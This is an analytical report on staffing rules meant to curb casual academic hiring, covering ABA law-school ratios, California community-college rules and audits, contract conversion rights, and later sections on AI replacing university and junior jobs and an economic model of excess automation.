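The American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, applied numerical rules. Its approval matters because many states let only graduates of ABA-approved schools take the bar exam. From 1978, the ABA presumed that a school was breaking its standards if it had 30 or more students per full-time teacher. Only teachers with tenure, on the tenure track or with similar job security counted toward this ratio.

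In 1993, the American Bar Association (ABA) refused to approve the Massachusetts School of Law, which relied heavily on practising lawyers to teach so that it could keep its degree affordable. The school had 293 full-time and 515 part-time students, but only six teachers who met the ABA's definition of full-time. The ABA gave eleven reasons for refusing, including the student-faculty ratio and the reliance on adjuncts.

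The ABA's ratio avoided the main faults of the other checks. Tenure protected only people who already had it, but the ratio applied to a school's whole teaching staff, so a school could not get round it by waiting for professors to retire. Most accreditors had no such number to enforce, and faculty senates could not threaten a school's income as the ABA could. A new school also had to satisfy the ABA before it won approval, while regional accreditors often had to deal with hiring that had gone on for years.

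The rule soon changed. The rejected school sued the ABA for restricting competition. It lost, but its suit prompted the Department of Justice to investigate, and a 1996 settlement required the ABA to review how it calculated the ratio. The ABA then let schools count each adjunct as a fifth of a full-time teacher, up to a cap. Almost every approved school now had a ratio of 30 to 1 or lower, so the ratio was no longer very informative, and the ABA dropped it in 2014.

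In the same revision, the ABA said explicitly that full-time faculty must teach either more than half of a law school's credit hours or two thirds of its student contact hours. Three years later, it proposed removing that requirement so that schools would have more freedom to innovate. One dean wrote in support, while thirteen individuals and groups objected, including associations of law teachers. The ABA withdrew the proposal.

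Cross found, however, that none of the ABA's public sanctions since 2016 cited a shortage of full-time faculty. Part-timers made up about 60% of law school teachers in 2018–19. Schools weren't necessarily breaking the rule, since many adjuncts teach a single course, but the public couldn't check because the ABA did not require schools to publish the share of teaching done by full-time faculty.

Cross prefers the ABA's precise rule to vague standards, while accepting that it may make legal education more expensive. But in the 1920s, the ABA wanted to eliminate "commercialized" law schools, which were relatively open to applicants from marginalised groups. Requiring a minimum number of full-time teachers can protect students from badly staffed schools, but also established schools and professors from cheaper competitors.

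The ABA's authority is under attack again. The New York State Bar Association's *The Threat to ABA Accreditation of Legal Education* reports that in December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission described the ABA as having a monopoly on accrediting law schools. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Pressure Forces ABA Weakening of Law School DEI Standard* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the Trump administration and Republican-led states were challenging the ABA's role in certifying legal education. If states stop requiring an ABA-approved degree, law schools will have much less reason to follow the ABA's staffing rule.

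## What happened when rules were aimed directly at casual hiring?

The ABA's staffing rules applied only to law schools. California has used numerical rules on a much larger scale, in a community college system with about two million students in 73 local districts. Three rules there affect who teaches.

| Rule | What a district should do | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 75% goal (1988) | Have full-time faculty teach at least 75% of for-credit hours | No penalty |
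| Faculty Obligation Number | Employ a minimum number of full-time faculty, adjusted each year for enrolment | It loses revenue for each missing post |
| 50 Percent Law (1961) | Spend at least half of its education budget on classroom instructors | The state withholds money until it approves a plan |

"Full-time" in the first two rules refers mainly to the type of contract. According to the California State Auditor, districts typically hire full-time teachers expecting them to work towards tenure, while part-timers are temporary employees. The full-time share is therefore a fair guide to how much of the faculty is tenured or working towards tenure.

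The Faculty Obligation Number is a staffing floor, a rule that sets a minimum number or share of a given kind of worker. A district can miss the 75% goal every year without penalty, so that goal is not a staffing floor, though it resembles one.

### The 75% goal

The state auditor examined the goal in February 2023, more than thirty years after the legislature adopted it. Only 18 of the 73 districts had reached 75% at any time since 1999, and none had stayed there for more than five years. Across the system, the full-time share fell from 63% around 2003 (another passage of the audit gives 65%) to 55% in 2015, then recovered to nearly 60% in 2021. It was 60% in fall 2023, according to the *2022-23 California Community Colleges Academic Hiring Report* (2024) from the Chancellor's Office, the state agency that oversees the districts.

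Closing the gap would cost about $400 million a year. In fall 2023 the colleges had the equivalent of 31,572 full-time teachers, of whom 19,051 held full-time posts. To reach 75% with the same total, they would have needed about 4,600 more full-time posts and correspondingly fewer part-timers. The estimate applies the $86,000 difference in cost used earlier to each added post.

The official share also doesn't measure teaching, which is what the goal is about. It counts librarians and counsellors as full-time faculty, even if they teach no classes. It also counts professors on leave but not their replacements. If a professor with a 15-credit load goes on sabbatical and an adjunct takes over the classes, the official measure counts those 15 credits as full-time work, while the auditor's own measure counts them as part-time.

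The auditor recalculated the share of for-credit teaching done by full-time faculty at four districts. At Kern, it was 56%, compared with 65% on the official measure. At two of the other districts, the measures nearly agreed, so no simple correction would fix the official figures.

The Chancellor's Office replied that focusing on classroom hours alone could lead to layoffs of part-timers, much higher costs and worse results for students. It also argued that full-time faculty contribute outside the classroom, for example by developing courses and serving on committees. That is a good reason to hire more full-time faculty, but the official share still doesn't measure teaching.

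The full-time share can also rise when a district hires nobody. Between 2018–19 and 2021–22, the number of full-time teachers in the Los Rios district fell 9%, from 922 to 839, and the number of part-timers fell 17%, from 1,543 to 1,284. Full-timers therefore rose from about 37% of its teachers to about 40%. Enrolment across the state was falling at the time, and part-timers are easier to let go. Some of the recovery in the statewide share may have happened the same way.

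A bill in the California Legislature's 2019–20 session would have required five-year plans and cut the budgets of districts that did not hire enough full-time faculty to make progress toward the goal. In 2023 the auditor was still recommending yearly benchmarks and a way to promote compliance with them.

George Washington University, a private university in Washington, DC, has its own rule that at least 75% of its regular faculty should be tenured or on the tenure track. By 2025 it had also missed its target, for six years in a row. The university wrote the rule and controls the hiring budget, so a shortfall embarrasses its leaders but does not cost them money. Professors can at least cite a definite number when they complain.

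### Money for full-time posts

California also tried paying districts to hire. The legislature provided $50 million a year from 2018–19 and another $100 million a year from 2021–22, for a total of $450 million by 2022–23. The auditor examined how four districts used their shares.

Foothill-De Anza knowingly spent some of the money on part-timers. It used at least $378,000 of its $1.1 million this way in the first year, and in 2021–22 it used all $2.6 million it received from the new funding. The district said that hiring a full-time teacher can take up to a year and that it had understood it could spend the money on other teaching in the meantime. The auditor found the state's guidance clear and the spending improper. In later years the district used the money for full-time posts.

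San Diego created 13 posts with its first allocation, but they never cost more than 65% of what it received each year. About $4 million went unspent, and the district did not notice until the audit.

The other two districts, Kern and Los Rios, put the money into their general funds and did not track it separately. Both pointed out that their new full-time hires had cost more than the state gave them. But that would also be true of a district that would have made the same hires anyway and used the state's money to free up its own. To show that the grant had added posts, a district would need to know how many it would have filled without the grant.

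The state has since tightened the rules. Section 87891 of the California Education Code has required each district to report every March since 2024 on how much of the money it used, how many posts it filled and how much of the teaching its full-time faculty did. Section 87892 requires the Chancellor's Office to publish every district's results each May, and section 87893 requires a policy for verifying that the money is spent as intended. The Chancellor's Office now tells districts on its *Full Time Faculty Compensation* page to track the money in their accounts and identify the posts it pays for. These duties make misuse easier to spot, but they don't make the 75% goal enforceable.

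The first report under the new law, the Academic Hiring Report, shows that districts had spent 95% of the $450 million by June 2023. Most had spent their full share, but San Diego had spent only 55% of its share and Santa Barbara had spent none of its $5.1 million.

That report also suggests why the money made little difference to the full-time share. In 2022–23, districts offered full-time posts to 701 part-timers, 68% of their new full-time hires, which implies about 1,030 hires in all. In the same year, 860 full-time teachers retired or left, so about five in every six hires only replaced a departure. The net gain was about 170 posts, although $150 million would cover the cost of more than 1,100 additional professors. Without the money, full-time numbers might well have fallen.

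The new data on teaching also need checking. They show full-time faculty teaching 99% of course sections at Kern, which is hard to reconcile with the auditor's 56%, and only 15% at Long Beach. The report's summary puts the number of full-time posts at 16,304.6, which is almost exactly the legal minimum for that year and about 2,700 below the real count. Statewide, full-time faculty working alone taught 54% of students, measured in full-time equivalents. Leaving out Kern and Long Beach lowers this only to 53%. The true share of teaching is therefore probably several points below the official 60%, as the auditor suspected.

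### The Faculty Obligation Number

A district that falls below the minimum set by its Faculty Obligation Number loses revenue equal to the number of missing posts times the average cost of replacing them, according to the Chancellor's Office's *Full-Time Faculty Obligation* page. If that cost is close to what the district saves by using a part-timer instead, it gains little by leaving a required post empty.

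The minimum is the previous year's figure, adjusted for changes in state-funded enrolment. The Chancellor's Office's *Full-Time Faculty Obligation Number (FON) Workbook* shows the calculation for fall 2025. Palomar, near San Diego, started with a minimum of 256.1 posts. Its funded enrolment was due to fall from the equivalent of 16,315 full-time students to 14,883. The state expected to be about 2.4% short of the money to pay for this, so the calculation reduced the second figure to 14,525. The resulting 11% fall in enrolment cut Palomar's minimum by 29 posts, to 227.1.

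Other details make the rule more lenient. The state calculates each minimum twice during the year and uses the lower result. In fall 2024 this lowered the statewide minimum by about 8%, from 16,466 posts to 15,172. When the system's governing board decides that the state budget is too tight to increase the minimums in full, a district may comply by maintaining its full-time percentage instead of its number of posts.

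The California Code of Regulations connects the minimum to the 75% goal. When the state provides certain "program improvement" funds, a district's minimum rises by the number of posts the money would pay for. Without those funds, the minimum changes only with enrolment. The auditor found that the statewide minimum had fallen slightly over twenty years, so a district could comply every year without getting closer to 75%.

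Most districts are also well above their minimums. According to the Chancellor's Office's *Fall 2026 Compliance FON* (2026), districts together had to employ 15,584 full-time faculty in fall 2025 and reported 18,891, about 21% more. San Francisco had to employ 131 and reported 339, so it could have eliminated 60% of its full-time posts without paying a penalty.

The rule can hardly be what keeps professors employed in such districts. It may matter more in the few districts near their minimums. Cerritos, in Los Angeles County, had 278 full-time faculty in fall 2023, two short of its minimum of 280. Its minimum then fell to 262, and the Chancellor's Office's *Fall 2025 Compliance FON* shows that its full-time faculty fell to 269. In fall 2025 it had 270, one more than its new minimum of 269. The district seems to employ about as many full-time faculty as the rule requires.

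Victor Valley, a district in the desert north-east of Los Angeles, had 116 full-time faculty in fall 2023, nine below its minimum. Two years later it had 138, an increase of 19%, while the statewide total fell by about 1%. Its minimum had risen to 141 by then, so it was still three short, and it was the only district below its minimum that fall. The threat of a penalty could explain the hiring, but so could the state's hiring money, and two districts are too few to tell.

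A much better test is under way. The statewide minimum rose by 11% for fall 2026, to 17,289 posts. If every district kept the faculty it reported a year earlier, 16 districts would fall below their new minimums by a total of about 250 posts, including 59 at Kern. Districts had to report their fall 2026 numbers by November 1. If those 16 hired noticeably more than districts that were already above their new minimums, that would be good evidence that the minimum affects hiring when it is high enough.

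### The 50 Percent Law

The older and broader 50 Percent Law requires each district to spend at least half of its "current expense of education" on salaries and certain benefits for classroom instructors and instructional aides. In an April 2025 audit of the law, the California State Auditor traced it to a state senate committee that wanted smaller classes and worried about money going to administration.

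The law never restricted casual hiring itself. An adjunct's pay counts towards the 50% just as a professor's does, so a district could comply with no permanent teachers at all. But the law does limit how a district can use the savings from casual hiring. Suppose a district that spends exactly half its budget on instructors replaces a professor with part-timers and saves $86,000. If it spends that money on administration, it drops below 50%. To comply, it has to put the money back into instructors' pay or cut the rest of its budget by $86,000 too.

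Districts clearly pay attention to the threshold. The Chancellor's Office's *2026 Fifty Percent Law Report* (2026) gives every district's rate for 2024–25:

| Share of spending on instructors | Districts |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 3 |
| 50% to 51% | 35 |
| 51% to 52% | 16 |
| Above 52% | 19 |

Nearly half the districts were within a percentage point above the 50% line, and 12 of them were within a tenth of a point. Almost no districts were just below it. The three that failed had rates of 47.1%, 42.1% and 28.9%. If the law had no influence, we would expect about as many districts at 49.5% as at 50.5%. Solano's published spending is $615 short of half, which rounds to 50.00%.

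Districts could have produced this pattern either by spending more on teaching or by relabelling other spending. The 2025 audit tested 300 transactions at ten districts and found that some districts had recorded non-teaching staff or other costs as instructors' pay. The errors made compliance look better than it was, and correcting them would have put some districts below 50%. The districts' outside accountants had missed these errors. The auditor blamed poor training and unclear guidance from the Chancellor's Office as well as the districts.

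The state enforces the law by withholding funds, but this penalty also has a gap, because eight districts collect so much in local property tax and student fees that they get no general state funding. Two of these, San Mateo and Napa Valley, failed in 2024–25. San Mateo has stayed between 40% and 43% for five years and was $17.5 million short in the latest one. (The third district that failed, Calbright, is a new online college that was still in a start-up period.) The other six locally funded districts complied even though the state had no money to withhold from them. Some districts may comply to stay off the published list of those that failed, which had only three names that year.

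Spending is also a poor measure of staffing. A district can meet the 50% requirement by giving its instructors a raise, without hiring anyone. The state doesn't collect data on class sizes, so nobody can say whether the law has made classes smaller. The law also hasn't stopped administrations from growing. Between 2013–14 and 2023–24, the number of administrators rose by 45% while faculty grew by 3%, though the auditor doubted the quality of these data. Districts most often said they needed the additional administrators to manage grant programmes, and the 50% calculation leaves out spending from restricted grants.

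Hiring counsellors and librarians helps a district meet its Faculty Obligation Number but makes it harder to comply with the 50 Percent Law, which counts their pay as non-teaching spending. The auditor estimated that counting library and counselling costs as instruction would raise the ten districts' rates by roughly two to six percentage points. Union and faculty senate representatives were open to the change if the state also raised the threshold above 50%, which some districts opposed. Five bills to amend the law between 2007 and 2024 all failed.

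### Conversion rights and longer contracts

California's three rules apply to totals, so they give an individual part-timer no claim to a better job. Other rules entitle individuals to more job security once they have done temporary work for long enough.

The University of California, which is separate from the community colleges, has such a rule in its contract with the lecturers' union. A lecturer who has taught in a department for six years and passes a review gets a continuing appointment with no end date. This is not tenure, but it removes the yearly worry about renewal. However, a department could let a lecturer's short contracts lapse before the six years were up, and the union complained about this turnover. In 2021 the union won a new contract with appointments of one, two and then three years before the six-year review, which gives a department fewer chances to drop someone quietly.

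The wait is much shorter at Vancouver Community College in Canada. Under its faculty agreement, a temporary instructor who has worked at least half-time for about two years normally becomes permanent without having to compete for the job. Someone can stop this, but the department doesn't have to request a new post and a dean doesn't have to rank it against others. At a university like Illinois State, where vacant posts go back to the centre, casual work continues unless someone approves a permanent job.

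Australia has tried to use national law to move casual workers into permanent jobs. From 2021, larger employers had to offer permanent work to casuals who had been employed for a year, with a regular pattern of hours for the last six months, unless there were reasonable grounds not to. University teaching fits this test badly because the hours stop between semesters and change with enrolment. Few casual academics qualified. In 2024 a new law let employees start the process. Australia has also limited most fixed-term contracts to two years, including renewals. Casual staffing at Australian universities has fallen since 2015, but the largest drop came before the 2021 law, so that law can explain only part of the change.

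Each of these rules sets a threshold that an employer can stay below. A two-year limit on temporary contracts might lead a department to make a teacher permanent, or to let them go after 23 months and hire someone new. The second choice is worse for the teacher than having no limit, and probably worse for the students too. It is most tempting when replacements are easy to find, as they are in fields with many unemployed PhDs.

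California's community colleges have a threshold based on hours. State law lets a district keep a part-timer on temporary terms if they teach no more than 67% of a full-time load, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1028* (2025). If a full load is 15 credits, the limit is ten credits, which allows three ordinary courses. To avoid giving someone a permanent job, a district can stop at three courses and hire another part-timer for the fourth. The first teacher then has to find more work elsewhere. Many part-timers do teach at several colleges, and the 67% limit gives districts a reason not to offer them enough courses to work at just one.

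The California Education Code also has a narrower rule that deals with this problem more directly. Section 87482 lets districts employ temporary nursing teachers for longer than usual, but not if the hire would raise the ratio of part-time to full-time nursing faculty. Districts that use this exception must also report that ratio for the three years before the hire. So a manager has to look at the overall mix of staff before making even one such appointment, which department chairs elsewhere rarely have to do.

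### Equal pay by the course

If part-time teaching cost as much as full-time teaching, colleges would have no financial reason to prefer it. Vancouver pays temporary and permanent instructors on the same scale, in proportion to their workload, so it can't save money by splitting a full-time job into part-time ones.

Matching professors' pay in California would nearly triple the cost of a part-timer with a full teaching load, from $45,000 to $131,000. Colleges could fairly object that a professor's salary also covers committee work and advising. If teaching made up three quarters of the job, equal pay for teaching would come to about $98,000, and a college would save about $33,000 by using part-timers. That is far more than the department's $3,000 share of the shared cost in the earlier model, so the department would still gain by replacing the professor.

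Part-timers would be much better off, however, and the institution would be less likely to lose out. A college that pays a fair price for teaching alone knows that it hasn't paid for committee work and must get that done another way. But equal pay wouldn't remove the other reasons for casual hiring, such as last-minute vacancies or uncertain enrolment, and it could lead a college with a fixed budget to offer fewer classes.

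### What the more effective rules had in common

The clearest successes came from rules that changed the posts themselves. Western Michigan University's tenured share rose after a union contract opened tenure to specialist teachers. The contract let people who were already doing the work move into the tenure system, so it didn't depend on dozens of departments each choosing to hire more professors.

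Rules about totals seem to influence managers when the threshold is close to current practice. Districts cluster just above the 50% minimum for instructors' pay because an ordinary budget decision could take them below it. San Francisco's faculty minimum is so far below its actual staffing that hardly any decision would breach it. The 75% goal was so far above most districts' share that hiring one more professor made no visible difference. A floor that starts near the current level and rises a little each year would avoid both problems. The auditor proposed roughly this for the 75% goal.

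A penalty helps if it reaches the organisation that breaks the rule. California can fine a district for each missing professor, but it has no state funding to withhold from San Mateo. George Washington's leaders would have had to penalise themselves. Still, six locally funded districts met the 50% requirement without any threat of a penalty, which suggests that a clear number and a published list can bring about some compliance.

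What a rule measures matters as much as the penalty for breaking it. The 50 Percent Law has the strongest visible effect on reported figures, but it measures spending, so a district can comply by giving raises, hiring adjuncts or classifying expenses generously. The Faculty Obligation Number counts full-time posts, which are harder to relabel, but it doesn't limit how many part-timers work alongside them. A district could add three part-timers for every professor and still comply. To stop the full-time share from falling, the required number of full-time posts would have to grow with the total amount of teaching, including teaching by temporary staff.

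Finally, replacing enough part-timers to reach 75% would cost about $400 million a year, and the state provided $150 million. Without the rest of the money, districts held to a strict floor would have had to cut something else, perhaps classes or counsellors. The rule would then have moved the shared cost of casual hiring to a part of the budget where managers could see it, without reducing it.

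## Is AI entering workplaces by the same route?

California's three rules count teachers and spending, but not work that a college hands to an AI system. A college could satisfy all of them while using an AI system to mark its students' essays. AI substitution means having an AI system do work that a person was, or would have been, paid to do. If it is spreading through many small decisions, official staffing figures may miss much of it.

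### AI in place of missing assistants

The most recent evidence from universities is the AAUP's December 2026 report on AI. In April, the association's committee on technology surveyed more than 200 full-time and part-time teachers. Whitford (2026), in *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use*, describes the survey as qualitative and not representative of all AAUP members. The survey can show some of the ways AI enters a department, but not how common they are.

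Several respondents said they used AI to make up for the loss of teaching assistants, graders and administrative staff. One part-time social scientist uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a "teaching assistant" because the campus has no human ones. A tenured law professor said expectations were rising and the workload was becoming unmanageable for people who didn't use AI.

In most of these accounts, the assistants were gone before AI arrived, so AI didn't push them out, but it may stop the college from replacing them. A department has a strong case for a new grader when nobody is marking the papers, but the request looks less urgent once AI is marking them. Similarly, at Illinois State, a request for a professor looks less urgent after a temporary teacher has covered the courses for a year.

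One respondent described a more deliberate approach, in which administrators "hope to cut staff and have AI make up the deficit". The respondent said librarians had been told to use AI to cope with understaffing that was expected to become permanent. This is weak evidence, because it is one anonymous person's account of other people's jobs. If it is accurate, the librarians' managers decided to do without more staff and used AI to make that bearable.

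Another respondent, on the tenure track in a science or engineering field, uses AI for presentations, study guides, emails and grading papers, and said, "I handle the teaching, and AI handles the administration." Most teachers would probably count grading as teaching, but someone who thinks of it as administration can hand it to AI without feeling that much has changed. The college doesn't have to approve the change either. Hiring an adjunct, however casually, left a contract and a line in a budget, while a professor who starts grading with a chatbot may leave no record.

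Britt Paris, who chairs the AAUP committee, calls AI a "tool of austerity" for many professors. The AAUP was already worried before this survey. AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) named job losses and more intense work as threats, and teachers who share those worries may have been more likely to respond to the survey. Colleges had gaps to fill after the staff cuts of 2025, but financial pressure is enough to explain many of those cuts without AI.

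### Central purchases and local uses

Few universities seem to have a plan for AI. In *From AI Use to Funding Cuts*, Whitford (2026) reports that about seven in ten provosts used AI in their own work at least once a week, but only one in ten said their institution had a centralised AI strategy. A larger share of the deans Kezar and Gehrke surveyed about contingent hiring, one in three, reported a campus staffing plan.

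According to Insight Into Academia's *AAUP Report Urges Faculty Oversight in AI Adoption Across Higher Education*, the AAUP's 2025 report found growing concern that AI was entering teaching, research and administration unchecked, often without faculty input. The report drew on a survey of 500 members at nearly 200 campuses.

Both findings would make sense if administrators buy AI centrally without planning what work it will replace. A university can sign one contract that gives everyone a chatbot and leave each department to find uses for it. Suppose a department pays a grader $20,000 a year. If it uses the chatbot instead, it keeps the whole $20,000, because the chatbot comes out of someone else's budget. An adjunct, by contrast, costs the department something. Central buying can therefore make it more tempting for departments to replace graders, even if no central administrator wants fewer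 of them.

Some of these purchases are large. *California Community Colleges wants AI funded to tune of $195M* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that the college system requested $195 million for AI in its state budget proposal for 2027–28 and stressed the importance of unified AI practices and policies. The state provides $150 million a year for full-time faculty posts in the same colleges. The request is not a plan to cut staff, and a unified policy could limit the replacement of staff with AI as easily as encourage it.

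*AI is Destroying the University and Learning Itself*, an opinion essay in Current Affairs, objects that California State University, a separate system, was spending millions on OpenAI's products while longtime lecturers received layoff notices. The timing doesn't show that AI replaced the lecturers, though the spending may reflect poor priorities.

### Colleges designed around AI

Other institutions have planned to use AI teachers from the start. Times Higher Education's *Degree-awarding powers for new provider with AI-taught courses* describes the London School of Innovation, which assigns students AI "private tutors" instead of lectures by academics. The school's director of education said that gaining degree-awarding powers had "validated" the approach.

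The best-known case in the United States is Maestro University, a for-profit online institution. *The AI College* (2026), an investigation published in September by the Washington think tank New America, describes how the school replaced instructors with a chatbot. The investigation found a pattern of policy failures, potential legal violations and widespread frustration among students.

By then, two accreditors had acted against Maestro institutions. Maestro Education Group bought Bottega University, in Salt Lake City, in December 2025 and renamed it Maestro University. The group also owns 20% of a separate institution, Maestro College. The college's accreditor, the Council on Occupational Education, issued repeated warnings from March 2026 and announced on July 14 that it would revoke the college's accreditation, subject to appeal.

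The university has a different accreditor, the Distance Education Accrediting Commission (DEAC). In a July 17 letter, DEAC (2026) ordered the university to show why it should keep its accreditation. The commission was worried about the owner's record at Maestro College and about misleading public statements on the two institutions' connection. It had also received a complaint that the group was moving the college's online students to the university to get around the college's problems.

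The university categorically denied having any such plan. The group's leaders apologised for its actions and said they were committed to meeting the accreditor's standards. But the group removed the disputed material from its public website without correcting it, and by July 8 people had to log in to read about the relationship. The group also withdrew the university's application to take part in federal student aid. The university keeps its accreditation while the order is in force. Its evidence was due on December 1, and the commission plans to review it in January 2027.

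In its letter, the commission does not object to the lack of human teachers. It asks for evidence that the adaptive tutoring "can outperform traditional universities", as the university's website claims, but this request concerns advertising. The standards the commission cites cover matters such as ownership, planning and fees. An honest, well-run college with the same chatbot might have met them all, whether or not it complied with laws requiring human instructors. Jones International University had likewise won accreditation with an almost entirely adjunct faculty.

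At both institutions, someone designed a college around AI rather than adopting it gradually through uncoordinated budget decisions. The founders of many for-profit colleges had likewise chosen, earlier, to rely on part-time teachers.

### Growth without layoffs

Wake Tech, a community college in North Carolina, looks like a counterexample. The EDU Ledger's *Wake Tech Uses 21 AI Agents to Handle Enrollment Growth Without Layoffs* (2026) reports that, according to the college, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision) have helped it cope with rapid growth. The college says that people still make decisions that involve empathy, exceptions and student well-being.

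It is a counterexample on layoffs, but substitution can also happen without them. Suppose a college has 20,000 students and 200 support staff. If enrolment grows by 10%, it needs 20 more staff to keep the same ratio of staff to students. If AI does the extra work instead, nobody loses a job, but the college never creates those 20 jobs. American universities similarly reduced the tenured share of their teachers after 2002 by adding other teachers faster than tenured professors.

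The comparison may be unfair to Wake Tech. If it could not have afforded more staff, its AI agents replaced nobody and gave students help they would otherwise have gone without. It also decided which kinds of work to keep for people, which few universities seem to have done for professors. That rule will be hard to apply, because if students' requests go to an AI agent first, a person may see an unusual one only if the agent flags it.

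### Fewer junior jobs

The best evidence that AI displaces people by attrition in the wider economy comes from junior hiring. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) uses résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an AI adopter if the firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations.

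From early 2023, junior employment at the adopting firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment did not. Most of the difference came from slower hiring rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs, so layoff figures alone would not have shown it.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a similar pattern in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

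AI may not be the whole cause of the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back around the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the decline when they left out technology firms, which makes this explanation less likely. But a firm that needs to save money for any reason may stop hiring beginners before it dismisses experienced staff. A firm that advertises for an AI specialist may also have already been planning to reorganise.

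*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. This doesn't contradict the other two studies of the same period, because young people in highly exposed jobs make up a small part of the workforce. It does count against any claim that AI had already displaced workers on a large scale. All three studies use data from before 2026, so they can't measure the effects of the more capable systems released since.

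If the junior hiring results hold up, attrition could work much faster in firms than it did in universities. A professor may stay for 30 years, so a university that stops replacing professors loses only about 3% of them a year. If junior analysts typically leave or move up after three years, a firm that stops hiring them could lose about a third of them in the first year. These firms also kept their experienced staff and hired fewer beginners, whereas universities failed to replace retiring professors. Hiring fewer beginners could leave the firms short of experienced people later.

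### The AI Layoff Trap

A firm that replaces staff with AI saves their wages, but those people then have less to spend, and much of the lost spending would have gone to other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this could lead firms to automate more than is good even for their own profits.

Their model has several identical firms in one industry. Each firm chooses what share of its jobs to automate. Four quantities determine the choice, and the dollar values here are the paper's illustrative ones scaled to a wage of $100:

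- *s* is what the firm saves on each job it automates, the wage minus the cost of the AI. If the AI costs $30, *s* is $70.
- *ℓ* is the spending that the whole industry loses for each automated job. If the displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, *ℓ* is half of $70, or $35.
- *N* is the number of firms, here 7.
- *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm moves on to less suitable jobs. Here it is $100, so automating the next job costs an extra $35 if the firm has already automated 35% of its jobs.

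All seven firms share the industry's lost sales equally, so a firm that automates a job loses only $35 ÷ 7 = $5 of its own revenue. It keeps automating until the extra difficulty uses up the remaining $65, which happens at 65% of jobs. If the firms chose a common rate to maximise their total profit, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35%.

In general, each firm alone chooses (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*, while the firms together would choose (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The difference is the paper's main result:

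excess automation = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

With the values above, it is $35 × (6/7) ÷ $100, or 30 percentage points. The next table shows how this affects a firm, compared with a world where nobody automates. The amounts are averages per original job, rounded to the nearest ten cents.

| | Firms choose together | Each firm chooses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs automated | 35% | 65% |
| Saved wages, minus cost of AI | $24.50 | $45.50 |
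| Cost of fitting AI into the work | $6.10 | $21.10 |
| Lost sales | $12.30 | $22.80 |
| Gain in profit | $6.10 | $1.60 |
| Fall in workers' total income | 24.5% | 45.5% |

The firms lose about three quarters of the profit they could have made from AI, and workers lose more income too. A firm can't avoid this loss by holding back. If one firm stops at 35% while the other six go to 65%, it still suffers most of the lost sales and ends up about $2.90 per job worse off than if nobody had automated. Like the department chair in the earlier model, a manager could understand the whole problem and still automate.

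The excess grows with the number of competitors because each firm bears less of the loss. A monopolist bears all of it, so it has no excess. More productive AI also increases the excess, since each firm hopes to outproduce its rivals and take some of their customers. When they all do this, those gains cancel out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that prices would also fall, so they don't conclude that more productive AI makes society worse off overall.

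In the paper's starkest result, all the firms can automate every job and end up with lower profits than if none had automated any. This also requires that automation not get harder as it spreads, and that the lost spending be larger than the saving. With the spending assumptions above, the second condition means that AI must cost more than $65 for every $100 of wages it replaces. If AI is much cheaper than that and easy to install, full automation is the most profitable choice for the firms as a group, though workers still lose their wages. Competition therefore pushes firms to automate more than is profitable for them as a group only if AI is fairly expensive or hard to fit into the work.

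### Which policies correct the excess

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six responses.

| Policy | Effect on excess automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on each automated job | Removes it | The firm pays for the sales its rivals lose |
| Retraining | Reduces it | Displaced workers recover more of their income |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Reduces it | Workers spend part of the profits |
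| Universal basic income | None | Everyone gets the same payment, however much firms automate |
| Tax on profits | None | The most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it |
| Agreement between firms | Reduces it at most, unless every firm joins | Each firm gains by breaking the agreement |

In the example, the right tax is $30 for each automated job. The tax cuts the firm's saving per job, after its own $5 of lost sales, from $65 to $35, so the firm stops automating at 35%. If retraining let displaced workers recover all their lost income, there would be no excess automation to correct. If they ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little, and the best policy would be a subsidy.

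A government would find this tax hard to collect because it would have to know how many jobs each firm had automated. If only one country charged it, firms could avoid it by automating elsewhere. Basic income's failure to reduce automation isn't a reason to reject it, because, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note, it would still raise living standards for people who had lost their jobs.

These results depend on a very simple model in which identical firms choose once. In the basic version, AI and people produce the same output, wages stay fixed, and owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that the excess usually shrinks but remains, for example when wages fall or owners spend some of their profits.

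The model also has no central bank. If a central bank or government offset displaced workers' spending cuts, firms would lose fewer sales and *ℓ* would be smaller. Such policies work imperfectly and with delays, so they might not remove the problem, but they could make it much less serious than the example suggests.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are also cautious about whether the trap has begun. When they wrote in March 2026, displacement had not reached the scale or speed at which the effect would be visible, and they describe the trap as a structural vulnerability rather than a current crisis. They would look for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. This combination is most likely in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support and software services.

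### How lost spending differs from a university's shared cost

Both this model and the earlier one divide a loss by the number of decision-makers. When a department replaces a professor, most of the shared loss stays inside the university, where a president is responsible for all the departments. A firm's layoffs, however, also reduce its rivals' sales, which its chief executive is not responsible for, so the layoff model needs a government to impose a tax.

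The losses also differ in kind. A university that relies on adjuncts may lose people who can review courses or object to a bad decision. The layoff model assumes that AI does each job at least as well as a person would and includes no cost for checking the AI's work, so a firm in the model could automate too much and still supervise its AI well.

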